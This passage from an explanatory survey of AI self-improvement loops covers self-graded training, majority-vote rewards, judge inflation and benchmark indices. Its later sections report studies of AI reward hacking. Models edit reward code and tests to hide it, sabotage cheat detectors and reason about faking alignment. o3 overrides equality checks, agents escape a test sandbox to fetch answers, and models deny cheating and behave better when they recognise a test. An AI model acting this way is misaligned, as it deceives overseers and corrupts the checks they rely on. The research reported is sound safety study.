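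In an earlier version of the project, the code that checked whether a small model had used its tools looked for the wrong field name. As a result, the tool-use component of the reward, which had a weight of 0.4, never registered anything, yet the total reward still rose. Nothing suggests that the agent exploited the bug on purpose. Austin discarded the affected versions and started again.

### What OpenAI's RSI Index measures

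OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model family, reports its models' scores on an "RSI Index" based on real research tasks: debugging research systems, speeding up kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%. The Sol score appears to be the latest published, although OpenAI has since released newer models.

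| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Writing kernels | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.7% | 1.7% | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| PostTrainBench-Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The index isn't a plain average of the four tests listed with it, since that would give Sol 47.3%. Luna, the smallest model in the family, did worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the tests and barely better on the fourth, debugging, yet has a slightly higher index. Either debugging counts for far more than the rest, or the index includes other tests. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, notes that OpenAI hasn't published the index's full tasks, weights or formula, and warns against reading 57.9% as a pass rate or as progress towards completing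 RSI. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) is an unrelated benchmark with a similar name.

Despite its name, the RSI Index measures whether a model can do pieces of AI research. OpenAI runs it on a finished model, and that model doesn't build a successor that then takes the same test. The ignition test for AIDE² checked whether a better system is also better at making improvements, but the RSI Index doesn't.

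In the closest thing to a real case, OpenAI's Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt, according to the news site The Decoder. An OpenAI researcher said this work might once have occupied a team of senior researchers. Luna is weaker than Sol, so Sol did not produce a better version of itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models it covers below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

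METR likewise doesn't believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, because cheating made its own measurement almost useless. METR estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a person would need. After it discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

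### The price of a reward

Because every reward requires a training run, the ai-trains-ai project needed about 1,750 runs for its 54 rounds, or roughly 32 a round. Ordinary reinforcement learning for large models can use many more attempts. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes training a very large model on programming tasks with 256 attempts a round, where each round took less than five minutes. A hundred such rounds would take about eight hours.

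The table shows the total time for an experiment the size of ai-trains-ai and for one with 100 rounds of 256 attempts, if each attempt requires a training run of an hour or a month.

| Length and order of training runs | 1,750 runs | 25,600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One hour each, one at a time | 73 days | 2.9 years |
| One hour each, a whole round at once | 2.3 days | 4.2 days |
| One month each, one at a time | 146 years | 2,133 years |
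| One month each, a whole round at once | 4.5 years | 8.3 years |

More computers can shorten a round to the length of a single run but no further, because the agent must learn from the rewards of one round before starting the next. At $3 an hour for an H100, 1,750 one-hour runs on a single processor would cost about $5,000. If each run took a month on 1,000 processors, they would cost about $3.8 billion, and the starting models would be long out of date by the end.

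These figures may be optimistic, since the score from one run is also unreliable. GPT-5.2's scores on PostTrainBench's tool-use test had a standard deviation of 41 points. Even if the standard deviation were only 10 points, it would take about 200 runs of each of two training recipes to tell a two-point improvement from luck with reasonable confidence.

Designers can reduce the compute needed for each reward by training smaller models or stopping runs early. In PostTrainBench, agents given one hour reached about 10 to 12%, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. But a reward based on the first day of a month-long run favours recipes that produce fast early progress, which may not produce the best final models. Learning from recorded sessions, as Gao and colleagues' models did, avoids much of this compute but requires good sessions to record.

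A small number of attempts also favours common exploits over rare good ideas. The judge flagged one in seven of Opus 4.6's attempts. If an agent cheated at that rate, a round of 32 attempts would contain four or five cheats on average. An honest method that the agent tried once in 10,000 attempts would have only a 16% chance of appearing at least once in 1,750 runs.

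## Models that grade their own training material

Having a model grade its own work takes much less compute than running a training job for every reward, and it lets the evaluator improve along with the model. But any grading error affects how the next model learns, and that model then grades the next round. The Red Queen Gödel Machine at least checked its new evaluators against human decisions. In the loops below, once training starts, the model relies mostly on its own judgement.

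### Learning from its own grades

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the higher-graded answer more likely and the lower-graded one less likely. The resulting model wrote and graded the next batch.

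GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It preferred the model's answer 9.9% of the time before any self-graded training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became slightly better at grading, perhaps because grading partly involves following instructions. Its ranking of two answers matched the human ranking 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end.

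Over the same two rounds, the average answer more than doubled in length. AI judges tend to favour long answers, which may explain part of the higher win rate. However, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models in blind comparisons. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew, and they leave open whether it could lead to reward hacking.

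The follow-up paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), reports that this kind of loop soon stops improving. The researchers used a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and chose the shortest of the top-graded answers to limit length. Over four rounds of self-grading, the win rate was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers then gave the model a third role, comparing pairs of its own gradings, and trained it to grade more like the better one. This raised the fourth-round result to 39.4%.

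However, after two rounds the average grade had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, and the bias towards high grades was growing. When nearly every answer gets close to full marks, the grades contain less information about which answer is better, so the model has less to learn from.

### Voting on the right answer

If a question has a single short answer, a model can answer it many times and treat the most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains that this can help as long as the most common answer is more likely to be right than a single attempt.

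Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also had the model write the questions. They began with two copies of the same model. One copy, the challenger, writes maths problems. The other, the solver, answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. The challenger's reward depends on how many of the ten answers agree with the official answer:

challenger reward = 1 − 2 × |share in agreement − 0.5|

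The challenger earns 1 if five answers agree and 0.2 if nine agree. It loses some of this reward when its problems are too similar. The solver then trains on problems where three to seven answers agreed, and earns a reward for giving the official answer.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues checked the official answers with GPT-4o and, in a separate sample, with Gemini.

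| Round | Official answers correct, by GPT-4o | Official answers correct, by Gemini | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5 |

The model improved for three rounds and then got worse, though it stayed well above its starting score. The early gains were real, since training only on maths also raised its scores on general reasoning tests. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round.

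The challenger's reward is probably one reason the official answers became less accurate. A solver may give inconsistent answers because a problem is difficult or badly worded, and the challenger earns the same reward either way. Even for a sound problem, five matching answers out of ten are weak evidence that the answer is right. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both roles, only 33% of its official answers were correct by the third round, and its maths score peaked after the first round.

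Some of these loops keep improving for longer. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that interpret images, average accuracy was still rising after five rounds. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not yet settled when training without checked answers works.

A model can also exploit majority voting, because answers earn the reward by agreeing, whether or not they are right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to answer 0 to every science question. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so they all received the full reward.

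*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three other experiments with Qwen models. Its own method, which also uses a reworded version of each question, kept training stable. In principle, a model that always answers 0 would still pass that check. R-Zero blocks this exploit by discarding any problem on which more than seven answers agree.

### Cheating and model collapse

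Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong official answers fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 71% of the official answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. This comparison isn't conclusive, since a small model may tolerate fewer errors. The researchers suggest another possible cause, model collapse, in which models lose variety by training on their own output.

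Suppose a model uses an unusual method in one out of every 1,000 solutions, and its successor trains on 1,000 of its solutions. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the method, in which case the successor can't learn it from that data. Over many generations, this removes rare methods, facts and phrases. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this early stage from late collapse, when the model's output covers only a narrow range.

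Model collapse can happen without any scoring or cheating. A perfect grader would stop a model from cheating, but the model could still lose variety by training on the same few correct methods. Adding human-written text can restore variety, but it doesn't fix a grader that accepts wrong answers.

Loss of variety can stall a loop because the model learns by comparing different attempts. If all four answers to a prompt are the same, none can be preferred over the others. Varied questions matter too. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for similar problems, R-Zero's average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

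Majority voting can cause cheating and collapse together. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, rewarding the model's most likely answer eventually makes the model give that answer every time. If the model initially gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, training on the vote will tend to eliminate the right one. If the most likely answer is correct, the model still loses variety, but it isn't cheating.

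*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the standard protection against collapse is to keep real human data in the training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes synthetic data as safe only while its share stays below a limit that depends on the task. With no human data, a language model's output eventually collapses to a single outcome. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human data to R-Zero by showing the challenger a few human-written examples and including human-written problems in the solver's training.

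*Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The proof's conditions can't hold for every loop, since R-Zero improved for three rounds with no human-written problems. This may be because R-Zero filters its problems and votes on the answers, so it doesn't simply copy its own output.

### Wrong answers that look right

Voting doesn't work for essays or research reports, because no two are the same. A judge has to read each one and decide whether it is good. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this kind of judging on GSM8K, where an answer key could reveal mistakes. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then accepted or rejected them without seeing the key. DPO then trained the model to favour the accepted answers. Zhou turned off the model's usual reasoning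 to keep accuracy low, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to accept.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to a separate set of test problems, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, the same as before. After three more rounds, the acceptance rate was still near 90% and accuracy had not clearly changed. When Zhou ran the same training with rewards based on the answer key, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by three points. This is good evidence that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflated scores.

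The model hadn't just learned the quirks of its own judge. Zhou gave its answers to other models, with these results in one of the three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

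The wrong answers that fooled the judge had become shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. This is misdirected gain, because the model got better at writing convincing errors. Requiring approval from all three judges during training didn't help. The share of wrong answers that fooled all three rose from 41% to 73%.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This stopped the cheating, with none of about 380 wrong answers accepted, but the model's accuracy still didn't improve.

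This method depends on the judge being able to solve the problems it grades, and here it could solve 93% of them when allowed to reason. In a separate programming experiment, making the smallest judge commit to its own answer first made its judgements slightly worse. A judge that solves a problem only one time in five will reject a correct answer four times out of five. A loop meant to take a model beyond its current abilities would keep producing cases where the judge can rarely solve the problem.

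Inflation was also less severe when the model made fewer mistakes, because the gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, it started with 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. Chance also matters. With a Gemma model, scores became inflated in three of five training runs.

### Two cycles of MASS

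*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on open-ended research. In its method, MASS, Qwen3.6-27B writes a plan that divides a task among copies of itself. It carries out the plan, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the plan. Once it has good plans for eight tasks, it carries out each one 18 times, ranks the results and trains on records of the top 15. Lee and colleagues remove the plan from these records, so the model learns to organise the work without being told how. The trained model then begins the next cycle.

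After two cycles, the model's score per output token on four research benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times its starting value. This ratio rises when scores improve or output gets shorter. On DSBench, a set of data-science tasks, the score itself rose only 2%, so most of the gain there came from shorter output.

The score rose most on MLR-Bench, where the model carries out machine-learning research and writes a paper. It went from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10. But a missing paper counts as zero, and the model delivered 50 of 60 papers, up from 31. The average score of the delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88, though these averages aren't exactly comparable because the two sets of papers cover different tasks. Finishing more often is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the research got better. On two coding benchmarks, the model did slightly worse than before.

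Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as outside judges and kept their verdicts out of training, so the model couldn't learn to satisfy them directly. Qwen's own judgements agreed with theirs 73% of the time at the start, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. In R-Zero, by contrast, the model's official answers became less accurate. But Zhou's experiment shows that judges from different companies can accept the same mistakes. Tests that run the model's code are better evidence, and gains on them were modest. The success rate on ScienceAgentBench, for example, rose from 28.8% to 31.7%.

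The outside judges could reveal cheating but couldn't prevent it. Inside the loop, MASS compares each result with an earlier one, so giving everything higher grades doesn't make a new plan win. The final selection is also lenient, because the model's judgement eliminates only two of the 18 attempts. Training uses 15 and validation uses one. Cheating would therefore have little effect at this stage, though it could still influence the model's earlier choice of plan.

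MASS also provides some evidence that the model became better at improving systems, based on a comparison similar to a swap test. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out both its own plans and those of the model trained for one cycle, and the trained model's plans won 64% of the comparisons. The trained model's plans may have been better partly because it judged or executed better while developing them, but those skills are also part of improving a system.

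The second cycle brought a larger gain than the first. After one cycle, the model beat the original in 53.9% of comparisons, and after another, it beat the first-cycle model in 60.8%. Two gains are too few to establish a trend, especially with only three test tasks. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model didn't decline until its fourth round. Cycles of the two methods aren't equivalent, but MASS would need to run for several more before anyone could say that it had avoided a similar decline.

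## Whether small cheats grow into larger ones

In a loop with an imperfect evaluator, minor cheating might lead to much worse cheating. A model rewarded for flattering its judge could go on to edit the judge's code, and its successors could find exploits that it could not. That would be misdirected gain, in which the skill that improves is cheating. A weaker possibility is that learning one cheat makes a model more likely to use others that are no more sophisticated. Several experiments have shown this weaker effect, but there is little evidence of steady escalation from one successor to the next.

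### From flattery to the reward code

In the Anthropic study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to make a language model's cheating escalate. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on a series of tasks, each rewarding a more serious kind of cheating than the last. At first the model could score well by agreeing with a user's political views. Later it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, they gave it a task it had never trained on, where it could edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward.

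The model altered the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In 7 of those 45 it also changed the tests, which would have hidden what it had done. A control model trained only to be helpful never altered the reward code in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to behave honestly in the early stages. Tampering became rarer but didn't disappear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that training the model to be harmless didn't eliminate tampering either. It also warns that the curriculum was artificial and may have no natural counterpart. Denison and colleagues chose the order of the stages and made sure that each step up earned a reward. They showed that a model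 can progress from flattery to tampering, but this might never happen in a self-improvement loop.

A tampering rate of 0.14% could still be enough for a loop to amplify. Denison and colleagues measured that rate before the model had trained on that final task. If tampering then earned a reward of 1 and honest work earned 0.2, as in the earlier example of a cheat that starts at 1%, tampering would make up 81% of attempts after five rounds.

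### One exploit and what came with it

A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), did not use such a ladder. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. One way was to exit the program with a success code before the tests ran. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew could be exploited.

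The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its answers. It also cooperated with malicious users. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

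The sabotage is the most worrying result for successor training, because a model in such a loop works on research code, possibly including the evaluator's. If it weakened a cheating detector, its successors' cheating would be harder to catch and could escalate. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train a successor with the weakened detector.

When the researchers told the model during training that the exploit was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reprints a very short version of the instruction, which describes reward hacking as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The likely explanation is that a model learns to associate forbidden cheating with bad behaviour in general, and permission breaks the association. In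 a self-improvement loop, permission would make the model less likely to sabotage research, but the lineage could still stall on the exploit.

Other researchers have reproduced the cheating more easily than the wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, an online post, describes an attempt by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The open models they used, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour varied between models and runs. It appeared mainly in tests where a model could disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. The post's own experiment, which used only reinforcement learning, also produced cheating but no other serious misbehaviour. The invented documents in Anthropic's study may have contributed to the wider misbehaviour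 seen there.

The same post summarises a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues that comes closer to showing small cheats growing into larger ones. They trained models on example conversations in which an assistant cheated at low-stakes tasks. The models then cheated on unfamiliar tasks, sometimes more seriously than in the examples, but only some of the models misbehaved in other ways.

Giving a model good values before reinforcement learning may not do much to prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested character training, which teaches a model to follow a written description of how it should behave. After this training, a 20-billion-parameter open model still learned to cheat when reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

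### Cheating on AI research tasks

In all these experiments, the researchers set out to produce cheating, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports it in models that companies had trained for ordinary use. The report concentrates on OpenAI's o3. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which is more than 43 times the HCAST rate. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

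Some of these exploits were already elaborate. When METR asked for a fast kernel, o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the test had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on. In another case, o3 redefined what it meant for two results to be equal, so every comparison succeeded.

METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. If a company asked a model to improve its own training code, the model would often face hard tasks and be able to read the whole scoring function.

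Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR added four different instructions to the prompt for one research task and ran o3 20 times with each. The model still planned to cheat in most runs when told to use the intended method, not to cheat or not to reward hack. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. When METR asked whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times, so ignorance doesn't explain the cheating.

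METR's tests gave o3 no reward for a high score, so METR infers that the model had learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. This is good evidence that cheating transfers, but it can't show whether the exploits became more elaborate over time, because METR saw only the finished model.

### Measuring what training selects for

Researchers have to follow a habit during training to see how it develops. In December 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes TSD as a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as cheating or a habit of thinking about the grader, more common. Apollo reports that the framework held up in tests across different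 reinforcement-learning pipelines. This finding is about the measuring method and doesn't imply that cheating tends to escalate. The hope is that developers can use TSD to find the pressure behind a bad trait and remove it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related approach, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For the simple rule in which each behaviour multiplies according to its reward, the equation is:

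change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

If each attempt either has the trait or lacks it, the covariance is the share of attempts with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in average reward between the two groups. For the earlier example of a cheat that starts at 1%, this gives the same rise to 4.8% after one round.

The equation also applies to traits that don't cause the reward. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.3. Perhaps the model thinks about the grader only when it reasons for a long time, and the long reasoning raises the reward. One round of training still raises the share of attempts with such thoughts from 10% to 18%. Training could therefore spread a habit that later helps the model cheat, even if it had nothing to do with cheating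 at first.

In simulated training runs, the equation matched the changes in a trait very closely. A trait that was absent at the start never appeared, as under the simple rule, so small cheats can lead to larger ones only by making the model more likely to try them.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tracked two models as they learned to write programs in a setting where they could also rewrite the tests. During roughly the first ten training steps, they often rewrote the tests, but mostly in ways that their own programs failed. They then switched to honest attempts. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, and this time their programs passed. The researchers suspect that the honest attempts had taught the models what a passing answer looks like. The models got better at cheating within a training run, but they kept using the same basic exploit, and once it worked reliably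 they had little to gain from making it more elaborate.

### One habit or many tricks

A general habit could spread further than any one exploit. *Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model, examines when training would favour "reward-seeking", in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and then does it. The post hypothesises that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

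Suppose training rotates through 100 kinds of task, one in each round, and each success multiplies a behaviour's odds by 1.1. After 100 rounds, the odds of a trick that works on only one kind of task have risen by 10%. The odds of a habit that works on all of them have risen about 13,800-fold, so the habit would overtake the trick even if it had started 10,000 times rarer. This example assumes that what the model learns on one kind of task carries over fully to the rest, which is the point in dispute.

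Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in real models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as the user, wanted another. They then checked whom each version tried to please. Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. However, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no such effect.

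Results on cheating itself also suggest a general habit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues gave ordinary programming problems to models that had learned to rewrite the test in an arithmetic game. One model's rate of apparent cheating was 38%, up from 3% before any of the training. The models cheated by writing the visible tests' expected answers into their programs, which is a simpler trick than rewriting a test. The cheating had therefore spread to a new kind of task without escalating.

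In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect cheats during training. They stored what the model learned from detected cheats in a separate set of weights, which they deleted afterwards. This could also prevent cheats that the monitor had missed, so different exploits seem to share some internal mechanisms, at least in the small models they tested.

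It is less clear how well the habit passes from one agent to the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), some agents first saw a record of previous work that included a cheat the evaluator had accepted, while others saw an empty record. When the same agents then worked on a new problem with an empty record, in the same conversation, 70% of the first group cheated, compared with 32% of the second. But when a fresh agent took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen the cheat, the rate was 39%. Much of the effect may therefore be lost if successors inherit only notes, although successors that inherit weights would keep whatever training had reinforced.

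Cheating could also increase from one generation of models to the next because the work gets harder, even if the models' tendency to cheat stayed the same. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight models 20 programming tasks and found that more of them tended to cheat on the harder tasks. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found a possible mechanism. The researchers used 1,774 stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating, to identify a pattern of activity inside three models that represents a task going badly. The pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated and rose before the models cheated. Artificially strengthening or weakening it changed how often they cheated.

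To demonstrate escalation, researchers would have to run a loop for many generations, test every successor on the same tasks, and find exploits that earlier generations couldn't have managed even with the same opportunity. None of these experiments did that. Zhou's comes closest, because its model learned to write more convincing wrong answers over a few rounds. In AIDE², the evolved agents cheated less than the original agent.

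### Whether newer models cheat less

Companies can change this trend from one model to the next by fixing exploitable tasks and training against cheating. Reinforcement learning without such measures may well make cheating more common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The version with extra reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9% of cases, and the other in 0.6%. According to the review, this evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one model family and one test.

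Two sets of tests from 2026 compare newer models. In July, AISI reported how often five models attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. The rates come from a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). In December, the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes these results. The table also includes Gray Swan figures from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), published by a Ukrainian news site.

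| Model | Test | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | AISI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gray Swan | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Gray Swan | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan | 62.8% |

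The two tests measure different things, so the fall from Sol's 12.6% to Astra's 0.8% doesn't show how much OpenAI's models improved. Gray Swan also counts some behaviour closer to carelessness, such as when an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. Within each test, though, stronger models don't generally cheat more. The three OpenAI models in AISI's test show no clear trend, with 67, 54 and 60 attempts to cheat in 475 runs each. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how a company trains its models, not only on how capable they are.

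A comparison on the same tasks also supports the view that better training helps. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own work and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. *Coding or Cheating?* goes further and concludes that recent Claude models have overcome their earlier cheating, but that seems premature because it tested Claude Opus 4.8 on only 20 tasks, and the newer Opus 5.5 still cheats in other tests.

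The cheating that remains may be harder to notice. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by an AI risk research institute, reports that exploits have grown longer and more complex, according to several sources. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Agents on PostTrainBench had also used test answers, but they only had to download them. The OpenAI agents had much the same aim, and they had the hacking skills to go further. More elaborate cheating can therefore come from greater general capability, without a history of smaller cheats.

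Models don't reliably admit to cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in AISI's test denied cheating when asked. AISI also couldn't catch every case by reading the models' written reasoning.

Some newer models may cheat less partly because they recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the sentence, but the improvement could look much larger on a test it recognised. Its descriptions of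 its solution were also sometimes false, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work.

Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can favour subtler exploits, as incomplete patching can. METR recommends using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring code, then fixing it instead of penalising the model.

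## The single capability factor and what cheating does to it

Forecasts of AI progress often use a single number that combines results from dozens of tests. An exploit that works on one test in forty hardly changes this number, but one that works on all of them raises it just as greater ability would.

### The g factor

The idea of a single number comes from human testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He proposed that all the tests draw on one general ability, which he called g.

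Researchers look for such a factor in the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The researchers then find the weighted total of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This total is the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, it accounts for this share of the variation:

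share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

The first factor explains 10% of the variance in scores on ten unrelated tests, the equivalent of one test, and 55% if the tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60% as the usual figure for people.

A large share doesn't prove that one ability causes all the scores. As Krakauer explains, some psychologists accept g as a statistic but deny that it is a real thing in the mind. Scores might correlate because each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests have some of them in common. In a self-improvement loop, if one ability caused every score, a lineage that improved it would get better at everything. But if the factor is only a summary, a lineage can raise it by learning the tested skills one at a time, or by cheating.

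### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts language models on a single scale. (Anthropic also keeps an index of its own.) Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index puts the number of tests at 41. The formula comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

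C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the test's steepness. The S-shaped logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If a = 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the test's difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

A test's steepness determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a steepness of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steepness of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test is steep when its questions are about equally hard. A steep test separates models well, but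 only within a narrow range of capability.

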